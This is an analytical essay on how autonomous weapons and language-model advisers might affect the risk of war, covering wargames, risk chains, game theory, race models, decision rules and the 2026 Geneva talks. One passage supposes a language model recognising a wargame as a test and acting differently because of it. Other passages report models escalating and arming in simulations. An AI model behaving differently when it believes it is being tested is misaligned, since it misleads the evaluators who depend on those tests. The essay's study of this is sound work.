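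Wargames can include weapons of this narrower kind. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game so that small American and Russian units could fight with remotely operated or fully autonomous vehicles. The researchers wrote the vehicles' abilities into the rules and combat statistics. Such a game can help officers think about tactics, but the vehicles can fail only in ways the researchers thought of.

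The two kinds of software can still affect each other. A language model might advise a general to switch a drone fleet to autonomous operation, and the drones might then misidentify a target. If an army put a general-purpose model inside the weapon, a possibility raised in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the distinction would mostly disappear.

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, so the more immediate concern is their influence on human leaders. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials overloaded with information in a crisis may start approving a model's suggestions with little thought, which would in effect leave the decisions to the model. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, likewise expects people to keep the final say over nuclear weapons and wants wargames used to study how AI might influence their decisions.

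Games in which models play each other can't measure that influence, because they include no people to persuade. A better test would put teams of people in a position like Petrov's, where software reports an attack but other evidence suggests a false alarm. Researchers could give the software's report to a random half of the teams and compare how many in each half recommended retaliation. They could also vary whether the report included an explanation, or how often the software had been right before.

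The number of participants needed is a serious obstacle to such an experiment. If 20 per cent of teams would retaliate without the software's report and 40 per cent with it, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With four people in a team, as in Lin-Greenberg's game, that would take 640 officers or officials, three times as many experts as Lamparth and colleagues had in the larger version of their study. Detecting a smaller but still dangerous increase, from 20 to 25 per cent, would take more than 8,000 people.

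Surveys need fewer resources than wargames because people can answer alone in a few minutes. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more believable if an automated system backs them, since people then have less control over whether to carry them out. This fits how RAND's players used autonomy to signal resolve. But survey respondents don't argue with colleagues or face an opponent who reacts to their choices.

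### No one dies in a wargame

Human players know that they will go home afterwards whatever they decide. League and Dawson think that games also encourage people to act when real leaders might wait. *The Coming Storm*, a study of escalation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, provides some evidence of this. Most of its players felt a pull to escalate in every scenario once the conflict risked becoming a regional war, although they had little hope of gaining an advantage. A language model that escalates in a game may therefore be behaving more like the human players than like a government.

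A model may also recognise that it is in a test. The countries in Payne's simulation are called State Alpha and State Beta, and Beta's leader is an unpredictable man of humble origins who closely resembles Khrushchev. A model might use nuclear weapons more freely than it would recommend to a real president if it treated the crisis as a story or a strategy game, or be more cautious than usual if it took the exercise for a safety test. The direction of the error is unclear, so nobody can simply correct for it.

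Comparing two versions of the same game removes some of these problems. If artificial conditions make every team 10 percentage points more likely to attack, the rate for each group will be too high, but the difference between teams with and without a particular weapon will still be roughly right. CSIS used this method for *Algorithmic Stability*, running crisis games as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security, received different amounts of information about how far a rival had integrated AI into its forces. The method fails if the artificial conditions affect one group more than the other, which might happen if players find it easier to imagine dead pilots than a malfunctioning algorithm.

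League and Dawson propose a similar experiment for language models. They would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and vary only whether the players choose from a list and whether they receive a goal, which gives four combinations. About 80 runs of each would be enough to detect a rise in nuclear use from 20 to 40 per cent between any two combinations, consistent with their estimate of a few hundred runs in total. The experiment could take hours, whereas human games take months. It would help show whether Payne's result comes from his rules. Researchers would then have to repeat it with other models, since three models behaved so differently in his games.

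Finding out whether the models resemble real leaders would be harder. There has been no nuclear war between states to compare them with, and the obvious substitutes, such as the Cuban missile crisis, are in the models' training data. League and Dawson suggest starting with the exact historical record and gradually changing it to find when a model stops reproducing what happened. Researchers could then use the altered crises to compare models with human experts, although the experts also know how the Cuban missile crisis ended.

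## How can the effects be modelled mathematically?

A wargame can reveal a path to war, but turning assumptions about that path into a probability requires a model. Three kinds of model are useful. An event chain multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to a war. Game-theoretic models calculate what rival governments would choose if each considered the other's choice. In an agent-based simulation, many units or states follow simple rules, and the researcher observes what they do together.

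### Multiplying the steps to war

Suppose the autonomous patrols of two rivals have 20 dangerous encounters a year. In 1 per cent of them, one side's software wrongly opens fire. In 10 per cent of those cases the fighting spreads before people can stop it, and 5 per cent of the fights that spread become a major war. The expected number of major wars is 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.001 a year, so the annual risk is 0.1 per cent.

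All four inputs are invented, and a real analyst's estimate of each could easily be off by more than a factor of three. The table shows the result if all four are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction.

| | Inputs a third as large | Central guess | Inputs three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters a year | 6.7 | 20 | 60 |
| Software responds wrongly | 0.33% | 1% | 3% |
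| Fighting spreads before people stop it | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Fighting becomes a major war | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
| Annual risk of a major war | 0.001% | 0.1% | about 8% |

These extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because some inputs will probably be too high and others too low. The combined size of independent, equal errors grows with the square root of their number, so four errors together are about twice as large as one. Because each error here is a factor of three, doubling it means multiplying by three twice, which gives a factor of nine. If the analyst is 95 per cent sure of each input to within a factor of three, she can be about 95 per cent sure that the risk is between 0.01 and 0.9 per cent a year.

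The average over that range is nearly 0.2 per cent, about twice the central guess, because tripling the risk adds more than dividing it by three takes away. Multiplying best guesses together therefore tends to underestimate the expected number of wars.

The range widens again if the errors in her estimates share a cause. For example, if she has learned about crises mainly from exercises in which everyone stayed calm, she may underestimate all three probabilities. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the likely range is 0.003 to 3 per cent. With perfect correlation, it is as wide as the range in the table.

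The events can also share a cause, in which case multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer even if each average is known exactly. Suppose one year in ten is a crisis year, in which all four inputs are three times as high as in a calm year, but their long-run averages are the same as in the example. The average risk is then about 0.43 per cent a year, more than four times the chain's result, and nine tenths of it falls in the crisis years. This seems to me a more serious problem than the width of the range, since encounters, nervous officers and short deadlines tend to occur together.

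The chain also measures the total risk from these encounters, not the part that autonomy adds. To find that part, the analyst has to build a second chain for crewed aircraft and subtract its total from the first. Suppose crewed patrols would have 10 encounters a year, with a wrong response in 0.5 per cent of them. The fighting would spread in 5 per cent of those cases, and 10 per cent of the fights that spread would lead to a major war, because dead pilots make restraint harder. The annual risk from crewed patrols would then be 0.025 per cent, so autonomy would add 0.075 percentage points. But if each total could be wrong by a factor of nine, autonomy might instead reduce the risk.

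Evidence can refute some links in the chain. The example predicts one wrong response every five years. If a navy recorded five in five years, that would be strong evidence against the predicted rate, under which the chance of five or more is only about one in 270. The last link is much harder to test. The model predicts that fighting will spread once in 50 years and become a major war once in 1,000, so nobody could check the 5 per cent figure within a lifetime. A war that started in a way the analyst had not thought of would show that the chain was incomplete, but only after the war had begun.

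### A model of inadvertent nuclear war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a more elaborate chain to model the risk that American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch their missiles. It shows how much the method can do with real data, though it doesn't cover autonomous weapons.

The model follows the steps of the American warning system. When a sensor reports a possible attack, staff hold a first conference to investigate. If a second type of sensor confirms the report, they hold a second conference to assess the threat. Only the most convincing alarms lead to a third, at which the president decides whether to launch. Between 1977 and 1983, from 43 to 255 American alarms a year led to a first conference, and either none or two led to a second. No American alarm is known to have led to a third.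 Barrett and colleagues count one roughly equivalent Russian case, in 1995, when Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket.

Because the inputs were uncertain, they gave each one a range and drew 10,000 random sets of values. The annual chance of a US-Russian crisis, for example, ranged from 0 to 6 per cent, with 2 per cent as the most likely value. The resulting risk of inadvertent nuclear war had a mean of 2 per cent a year and a median of 0.9 per cent. Its 90 per cent range ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent, a factor of 350. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the mean fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

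The weakest input is the probability that a leader launches after a convincing false alarm. No leader has done so, so Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated using the historical record. After n alarms without a launch, the average probability is 1/(n + 2). With only one known alarm of this kind, the result is one in three, which comes mostly from the starting assumption. They acknowledge that the shortcomings of their approach may be most obvious here.

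Under the same method, lowering the rate of false alarms in the model reduced the risk less than proportionally. Fewer past alarms meant fewer cases in which staff had correctly declined to escalate one, so the model gave each remaining alarm a higher chance of reaching the president.

Comparisons between policies are probably more reliable than the totals, because many of the uncertain inputs affect both sides of a comparison equally. If one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the other's leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent. If both countries did so, it would fall to 0.3 per cent. An analyst could compare rules for autonomous patrols in the same way, for instance by estimating how much keeping the patrols farther apart would reduce the number of encounters.

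Barrett and colleagues treated most of their model's inputs as independent of each other, and assumed that terrorists would not deliberately time a nuclear attack for a crisis. They think that some inputs are too high, but that the total may still be too low because the model leaves out many ways for the system to fail. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

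### When fear feeds on itself

Governments choose how many patrols to send and how readily their weapons fire. An event chain takes those choices as given, whereas modellers use game theory to try to explain them. They specify the options open to each side and how much each side values the possible outcomes, then look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where neither side would gain if it alone changed its choices.

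In *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1980, first published in 1958), Schelling asked whether two rivals who both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. In his basic example, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being taken by surprise at −0.5. Each side also has a known probability, P, of attacking irrationally or by accident.

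If P is 40 per cent for the rival, waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.4. Attacking first is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so waiting is better. In general, waiting is better when P is less than 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. Here h is 0.5, so the limit is 50 per cent. A weapon that makes surprise attacks more valuable raises h and so lowers the limit, as in the earlier example of the two air forces.

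Schelling found that in this game, each side's fear of the other's fear either adds nothing to the probability of attack or makes war certain, rather than raising the probability step by step. If P is 20 per cent on both sides, neither has reason to attack and each knows that the other has none, so the danger stays at 20 per cent. If P rises just above 50 per cent on one side, both attack at once.

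Adding imperfect warning systems to his model produces a gradual spiral. A more sensitive system recognises a real attack sooner but also produces more false alarms, so a government that feels threatened and makes its system more sensitive becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same. Suppose each side has a 1 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, plus half the chance it thinks the other side has of attacking. Both probabilities settle at 2 per cent. If each side adds nine tenths instead of half, they settle at 10 per cent. This feedback resembles the exchange of fire between drones, but it acts on settings that people choose before anyone has fired.

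An autonomous weapon's firing threshold is a setting of this kind. With a lower threshold, the weapon misses fewer attackers but shoots at more harmless aircraft. Nuclear forces may already behave as Schelling feared, since Barrett and colleagues assume that the two countries require evidence from both satellites and radar in normal times but accept evidence from either in a crisis.

In Schelling's model, two equally dangerous rivals would do best if neither had a warning system, but they would struggle to enforce an agreement to go without one because neither can observe how the other interprets its alarms. He suggests that the richer side might instead pay to improve the other's system. However, some technical improvements, which he calls "perverse innovations", would lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

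Evidence that governments keep their thresholds fixed or relax them when tension rises could count against this model. The rules of engagement that would show this are mostly secret.

### How much autonomy would two rivals adopt?

A simple game shows how each of two states could adopt more autonomy than is good for either. State 1 chooses a level of autonomy a₁ and state 2 chooses a₂. The military advantage of state 1 depends on the difference between them, and the danger of unintended war depends on the total, so its payoff is:

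b(a₁ − a₂) − (c/2)(a₁ + a₂)²

Here b is the value of a lead and c measures how dangerous the technology is. State 2 has the same payoff with a₁ and a₂ swapped.

If state 1 raises its autonomy slightly, it gains b and loses c(a₁ + a₂) per unit of increase. It stops raising autonomy when the gain equals the loss, which happens when total autonomy is b/c. State 2 stops at the same total. If they adopt equal amounts, their advantages cancel and each is left with a loss of (c/2)(b/c)², or b²/(2c), compared with no loss if both had chosen zero.

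With b = 10 and c = 1, total autonomy is 10 and each state loses 50. Suppose engineers make the technology twice as safe, so that c = 0.5. If nobody changed their behaviour, each state's loss would fall to 25. But each government now finds it worthwhile to adopt more, so total autonomy rises to 20 and each state loses 100, twice as much as before the technology was made safer.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that each additional unit of autonomy is worth as much as the last. Suppose instead that the advantage is b times the logarithm of the ratio between the two states' levels of autonomy, so that a small lead matters less as both levels rise. Each state then loses exactly b however safe the technology is, because additional adoption cancels the improvement in safety. Improving safety does help if adoption is limited, say because each army has only five units' worth of equipment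 to automate. Both armies in the original example are already at that limit, so halving c cuts each state's loss from 50 to 25.

The conclusion that zero autonomy is best depends on leaving out soldiers' lives. Suppose each unit of autonomy also gives its owner a benefit of 10 by sparing soldiers, whatever the rival does. With c = 1, the best combined level of autonomy for the two states is 5, and each gains 12.5. Acting separately, they adopt a combined 20 and each loses 100. So the benefit justifies some autonomy in this game, but it also encourages the states to adopt far too much.

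The symmetric outcome is fragile too. The equations determine only the total number of units, so one state could adopt all 10 and gain 50 while the other adopted none and lost 150. If one government worries slightly less about accidents than the other, only that government adopts any. Real rivals rarely behave this way, which is a reason to distrust the exact numbers.

If each state can choose only between zero and five units of autonomy, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In the first example, a state that adopts alone gains 37.5 and its rival loses 62.5, while both lose 50 if both adopt. Whatever its rival does, each state does better by adopting. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle such conflicts, includes a similar scenario in which a defence minister must either limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment. It reports that Grok 4.1 Fast chose to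 accelerate deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

As long as P stays below the limit in Schelling's game, each side prefers peace if it expects peace, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals in this game may need only reassurance, but rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need an enforceable agreement. A government that mistakes one game for the other could reassure a rival that will exploit it, or threaten one that only wanted to feel safe.

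Even in a prisoner's dilemma, states that deal with each other for years may be able to keep a bargain without an outside enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* presents a model in which a state that is behind sometimes agrees to give up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries.

### Published models of technology races

Several researchers have modelled races in which each competitor can gain speed by giving up safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to deploy a powerful military technology. Each state has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, and more safety reduces its performance. The winner deploys the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability that deployment does not cause a disaster affecting both states.

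The race is more decisive when a given lead in performance makes winning more likely. If state 1's performance exceeds state 2's by d, state 1's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is the decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, state 1 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 98 per cent of the time if m is 20. States usually cut safety more when the race is more decisive.

In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both sides know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how bad it is to lose the race, on a scale from 0 to 1. With enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 gives 90 per cent. A close race is very dangerous in this case because the leader risks losing if it slows down.

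Information about a rival can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. If two states discover that they are far apart, they can relax, but if they discover that they are close, they may abandon safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. They illustrate this with four historical cases, including the secretive missile race of the 1950s and the space race, which began after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik. The cases fit the model but don't test it, because they are few and were chosen to illustrate it.

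The adoption game's safety paradox also appears in a published race model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that making the riskiest technologies safer can have little effect, or even increase the danger, if competitors were not yet using them. Competitors already using them have less room to respond by taking more risk, much like the armies at the limit in the adoption game.

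Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion about two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. The companies race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but endless racing is impossible in equilibrium if the risk is high. Hiding new capabilities for a while makes restraint harder to sustain, which is a stronger case for openness than Emery-Xu and colleagues make.

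The models disagree about how a competitor that is behind will behave. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, such a competitor holds back if it is not very capable or only moderately hostile, but cuts corners if it is hostile and fairly close to the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides the best behavioural evidence. It tested human players and found that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. The experiment counts against any model in which laggards always give up, although losing a laboratory game matters much less than losing a war.

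Most of these models fit autonomous weapons imperfectly because they describe races that end when someone wins. Rivals will probably keep replacing one generation of drones with another, and the main danger then comes from using the weapons near each other for years. The adoption game fits better because it has no end point, but it also leaves out time, so players cannot learn or retaliate. The game would lose support if researchers found that armies with similar rivals did not automate more as accidents became rarer.

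### Many states following simple rules

Nobody can solve the equations by hand for 50 armed forces that differ in wealth, fear and geography. In an agent-based simulation, the modeller gives each force, or each drone, a few rules, and a computer calculates the consequences. The inputs are the rules, the starting conditions and who can affect whom. The output is usually many simulated histories. The modeller searches these for tipping points, where a small change in the inputs produces a large change in the outcome.

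In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a tipping point using the example of 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, another will riot if one person does, another if two do, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots alone. The two crowds are almost identical, yet this change cuts the number of rioters from 100 to one.

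If governments adopt autonomous weapons only after enough of their rivals have, the weapons' spread could be just as sensitive. Even a survey that perfectly measured governments' average willingness to adopt them would not distinguish the two cases.

Tipping points can also come from imitation. In *To regulate or not* (2019), players race to develop AI either carefully or carelessly. Careless players are faster and spend nothing on precautions, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Players copy strategies that do well, so those strategies become more common.

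In a simplified version of that race, careless players finish 1.5 times as fast and can therefore enter 1.5 times as many races. The first to finish takes the whole prize, players of equal speed share it, and the only drawback of precautions is lower speed. If carelessness has an 80 per cent chance of causing a ruinous setback, caution spreads as long as at least 43 per cent of players start out careful. If the chance is 70 per cent, at least 82 per cent must start out careful. At 60 per cent, carelessness takes over from any starting mix, even though everyone would do better if everyone were careful. The setback in this model hurts only the careless player, whereas a war would also hurt the rival.

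Agent-based models of war go back decades. In 2003 the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman simulated states on a grid that could fight and conquer their neighbours. He wanted to explain why wars that kill ten times as many people are only two to three times as rare. His simulation produced a similar pattern, which depended on technological change altering when states chose to fight. This gives his rules some support, but it is only a first test, because other rules could produce the same pattern.

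The simulation in the previous section, in which language models ran eight countries, is a newer example that uses models instead of written rules. It produced results on arms races as well as escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* reports that military capacity rose on average over 14 turns with every model and in every scenario. This happened even though the countries could disarm and the game rewarded disarmament with more political stability and influence abroad. The researchers suspect that the models equated military spending with security.

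It is hard to draw conclusions about real governments from this. The same model played all eight countries in each run, so they shared any bias towards arming. The countries had no autonomous weapons, and the researchers set how much each action changed a country's military capacity. Unlike Cederman, they also could not read the rule that made the countries arm, which makes it harder to find the change that would have stopped them.

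### Where the numbers could come from

Before using one of these models to forecast, a researcher has to calibrate it by choosing inputs that fit the evidence, then validate it by checking its predictions against evidence she did not use for calibration.

Incident records are the most reliable source for the early events in a chain. But Barrett and colleagues had only seven years of American data, which were about thirty years old by then because the US military had stopped releasing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s. They had no comparable Russian figures, so they assumed that the Russian system behaved like the American one. Estimating an error rate also requires the total number of encounters, because five wrong responses in 50 encounters is a much higher rate than five in 5,000. That total is hard to establish because navies are more likely to report encounters that end in shooting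 than those that don't.

Near misses are evidence about later links, but researchers have to decide what counts as one. In the nuclear model, counting only the Cuban missile crisis gives one US-Russian crisis in 50 years, or 2 per cent a year. Counting three crises gives 6 per cent. It is also unclear whether a near miss shows that the system is dangerous or that its safeguards work. By the 1/(n + 2) method, one convincing false alarm in 37 years implies a risk of about 0.9 per cent a year. Finding nine more such alarms in the archives would raise the estimate to only about 2.3 per cent, because each additional alarm is also another occasion on which nobody launched.

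The absence of a war is a weak check on the estimated total risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war rule out only an annual risk above about 8 per cent. Their mean estimate of 2 per cent is consistent with that record, but so is an estimate a thousand times lower.

Wargames can supply numbers for decisions that few people have faced, such as how to respond to the loss of a drone. In Lin-Greenberg's seven games, only teams that had lost a crew chose strikes. A modeller who assumed beforehand that every strike rate was equally likely would estimate a rate of about 17 per cent after the loss of a drone and 80 per cent after the loss of a crewed aircraft. She might cautiously use the ratio between these rates, but not the rates themselves, to adjust the last link of her chain, since players may strike more readily than presidents do.

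Expert estimates can fill every remaining gap, but they can be biased. Barrett and colleagues used a survey of national security experts to estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism, but suspected that the answers were too high because the design of the questions pushed people towards larger numbers. Asking more experts the same questions would not have fixed this. Experts also draw on each other's work. Barrett and colleagues took their figures for the frequency of crises from the engineer Martin Hellman, so the nuclear model's median of 0.9 per cent does not independently confirm his earlier estimate of about 1 per cent a year.

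Researchers can test how well experts forecast events that happen often. They might ask naval officers to forecast how many times foreign drones will approach their ships next year, then give more weight to the officers whose forecasts were most accurate. An officer who forecasts encounters well may still be badly wrong about how often an encounter becomes a war, because she has seen hundreds of encounters but none that led to war.

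## How can governments decide when the models disagree?

Governments have to decide whether to buy, limit or ban autonomous weapons before anyone can tell them how often an encounter becomes a war. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities. A precautionary rule guards against the worst outcome. Under minimax regret, a government works out how far each option falls short of the best choice under each model, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In robust decision making, it looks for an option that does tolerably well across many models.

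### A table of lives saved and lost

Suppose a government can allow free use of autonomous weapons, limit their use or ban them. Over thirty years, free use would save 650,000 lives in conventional wars, a figure taken from Bogosian's rough estimate, and limited use would save 400,000. In one model, the weapons add nothing to the risk of a larger war. In a second, free use adds enough risk to cause a million deaths on average, and limiting use would remove four fifths of that added risk. All the numbers except Bogosian's are invented. The table gives the results in thousands of lives.

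| | No added war risk | Added war risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 650 | −350 | 550 |
| Limited use | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 650 |

The regret of an option is the gap between its result and the best result in the same column. If the weapons add risk, the best result is 200, so free use has a regret of 550. If they add none, the ban has a regret of 650. Limited use has a regret of at most 250 in either case, so minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, selects it. A strict version of precaution, which compares only the worst result of each option, also selects limited use, because its worst result is 200, compared with −350 for free use and 0 for the ban.

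Now suppose the limits remove only a tenth of the added risk.

| | No added war risk | Added war risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 650 | −350 | 350 |
| Limited use | 400 | −500 | 500 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 650 |

Minimax regret now favours free use, while strict precaution favours the ban. Limited use has the worst result of all because it gives up more than a third of the benefit but keeps nine tenths of the danger.

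With these numbers, limited use has the smallest maximum regret as long as the limits remove more than a quarter of the added risk. An official who can't estimate the probability of war may still be able to judge whether a particular limit would remove that much.

### Objections to the rules

Under the mild form of precaution in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. That would justify some limits on autonomous weapons but wouldn't help a government choose between limits and a ban. A government can use the strict version to choose, but the result depends on which dangers it lists. The tables assume that a ban would cause no more deaths than the present situation. If a ban might leave a law-abiding country too weak to deter an attack that kills 600,000 people, it has the worst possible outcome in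 the second table, and strict precaution favours free use.

With two options and two models, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the models as equally likely, even though it doesn't use probabilities explicitly. In the second table, free use beats a ban on average unless the chance that the weapons add risk is above 65 per cent. An official who thinks the chance is 80 per cent should prefer the ban, but she can't use that estimate under minimax regret.

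Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose a wider ban also covered piloted drones. Compared with the ordinary ban, it would lead to 100,000 more deaths if autonomous weapons add no risk and 400,000 fewer if they do. Adding it to the second table raises the largest regret of free use from 350 to 750, while that of the ordinary ban stays at 650. Minimax regret now favours the ordinary ban over free use, even though the outcomes of both are unchanged and the wider ban is not chosen.

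The choice also depends on how large the war could be. The earlier calculation assumed a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war and 4 billion deaths. On those figures, raising the risk by one part in 100 would cause 4 million deaths on average. Free use would then have a regret of 3.35 million, compared with 650,000 for the ban. Limits would have to remove about 74 per cent of the added risk, instead of 25 per cent, to do better than the ban.

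### Testing an option in many futures

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, which planners have used for problems such as water supply, where experts disagree about the future climate. The analyst tests a proposed policy under many combinations of assumptions to find those under which it fails. She then revises the policy to fix those failures and tests it again.

A small version of this uses twelve futures, which combine four levels of added risk with three levels of how well limits work. The weapons add zero, 250,000, one million or two million expected deaths, and the limits remove 10, 50 or 80 per cent of them. An option is tolerable if its expected death toll is within 300,000 of the best option's in the same future. Free use is tolerable in the six futures where the weapons add zero or 250,000 deaths, and a ban is tolerable in the six where they add one or two million.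 Limited use is tolerable in nine. It fails if the weapons add one million deaths and the limits remove only 10 per cent of them, or if the weapons add two million and the limits remove 10 or 50 per cent.

Nine out of twelve doesn't mean a 75 per cent chance of success, because the analyst chose the futures and nobody knows how likely each one is. The result also depends on the standard she chose. If a tolerable option had to come within 200,000 lives of the best, limited use would pass in only five futures and the other two options in six each.

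The list of failures is more useful than the score because it shows the government what to watch for. The government could allow limited patrols on condition that it withdraws them if dangerous encounters, which a navy can count, become more frequent. But this warning might come too late if the first serious failure started a war, and a government may refuse to withdraw weapons that its rival has kept.

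### Do the proposed limits work?

Requiring a person to approve any use of nuclear weapons is the easiest measure to defend. It could prevent a false alarm or software fault from causing a launch. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The evidence that this works is a few cases, such as Petrov's in 1983, in which someone rightly doubted a machine. Automation bias could turn the approval into a formality, and the rule does not stop a conventional drone from destroying an early-warning radar. But a country with secure submarines gives up almost nothing by adopting it, so it is the better choice under all three decision rules. A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders would give up more.

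Limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate address distribution shift and unplanned encounters between rival weapons. According to the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the UN expert group's September report calls on states to limit an operation's scale, target types, duration and geographical area, and to make sure, where feasible, that they can deactivate the weapon.

The weapons convention already sets a time limit for one kind of weapon that attacks without a human decision. Under its 1996 protocol on mines, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a clearance company had found nearly 2,000 duds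 in one of Kuwait's seven sectors, equal to about 1.7 per cent of all 118,000 and far more than the Pentagon's figures implied. The timers evidently stopped most of the mines, but failure rates measured before a war can be much too low, for timers as well as for recognition software.

A government can check by radar whether the other side is keeping to an area limit, but it can't easily inspect the other side's software. In September 2018 the two Koreas agreed to keep drones at least 10 kilometres from their land border in the west and 15 in the east. In December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed the border. South Korea failed to shoot any of them down, took about a week to establish that one had come close to the presidential office in Seoul, and sent its own drones north in response. No wider fighting followed, but the agreement collapsed within a year over other disputes. Small drones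 can therefore break such a limit before anyone notices, and a mutual limit may not survive the kind of crisis in which it would be most useful.

Shared incident channels are meant to stop a government from mistaking another side's malfunction for an ordered attack. Their record is mixed. In February 2023, the US defence secretary requested a call with his Chinese counterpart immediately after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and China declined. In March 2022, India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake and took two days to acknowledge it publicly, although the two armies had a hotline. They used the same hotline to arrange their ceasefire in May 2025. This suggests a channel helps most once both sides want to stop fighting, and may add little in the first minutes after a shooting, when each side is still working out what happened.

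Governments could also disclose test results. If a country had announced that its drones sometimes mistake jamming for an attack, a neighbour could avoid jamming them and would be more likely to believe a later claim of malfunction. A rival's planners might also be less likely to assume the worst. But an enemy could exploit the faults, so an army might publish how it tests its weapons and how often they fail, while keeping secret the images they misidentify.

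Of these measures, disclosure has the least evidence behind it. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model favours openness in all but the most decisive races, but nobody has tried it between states that both have weapons using machine learning. Disclosure can also go wrong, as it did before the 1995 rocket launch that alarmed Russia's warning system. Norway had notified Russia beforehand, but the notice did not reach the radar crews.

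### Acting alone or with a rival

A limit may work much better if two rivals both obey it than if only one does. Suppose each side's weapons cause half of the added risk, and a limit removes 40 per cent of the risk from the weapons it covers. If one state adopts the limit alone, the added risk falls by 20 per cent, which is less than the 25 per cent needed in the regret tables. If both states adopt it, the added risk falls by 40 per cent, which is enough. A limit twice as effective would be enough even if only one state adopted it.

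This assumes that the state saves as many lives whether or not its rival follows the same rule. It might save fewer, because the rival could exploit its restraint, as in the earlier adoption game. Some measures are still worth taking alone. A government that keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons reduces the danger from its own errors whatever its rival does, and one that programs its drones to respond weakly can stop an exchange of fire from escalating. But a government that gave up drones that hunt for mobile missiles when its rival did not would lose an advantage while its own missiles remained exposed.

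A mutual limit needs something that both sides can check. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) points out that earlier treaties capped nuclear arms and conventional forces by counting them, but nobody can see autonomy from outside. He therefore proposes regulating how people and machines share the work of an attack, through a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

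That avoids a pointless argument over which drones to count, but compliance is harder to verify than the size of a missile stockpile. Inspectors would probably have to rely on records like those from Altmann and Sauer's glass box. Limits on range, payload and patrol areas are easier to check but leave more of the software unregulated.

The expert group's new description of these weapons may complicate verification further. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the group dropped a requirement that the parts be "functionally integrated". A loose network could now qualify, in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and the closest weapon attacks. The group's chair said the new wording conveyed the same meaning. If it does not, two governments could sign the same limit and disagree about which equipment it covers, especially if the equipment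 in the network changes during an operation.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the expert group's work. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The member states gave the group two more years to work out an instrument, and in 2028 the group will recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

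The conference's president told AFP that some states refused to accept the word "negotiate" but agreed to "elaborate", according to the AFP report Blick published as *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre*. The new mandate still goes further than the previous one, which asked the group only for the elements of an instrument. The table, based on the documents described by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, compares the new mandate with two of the proposals.

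| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
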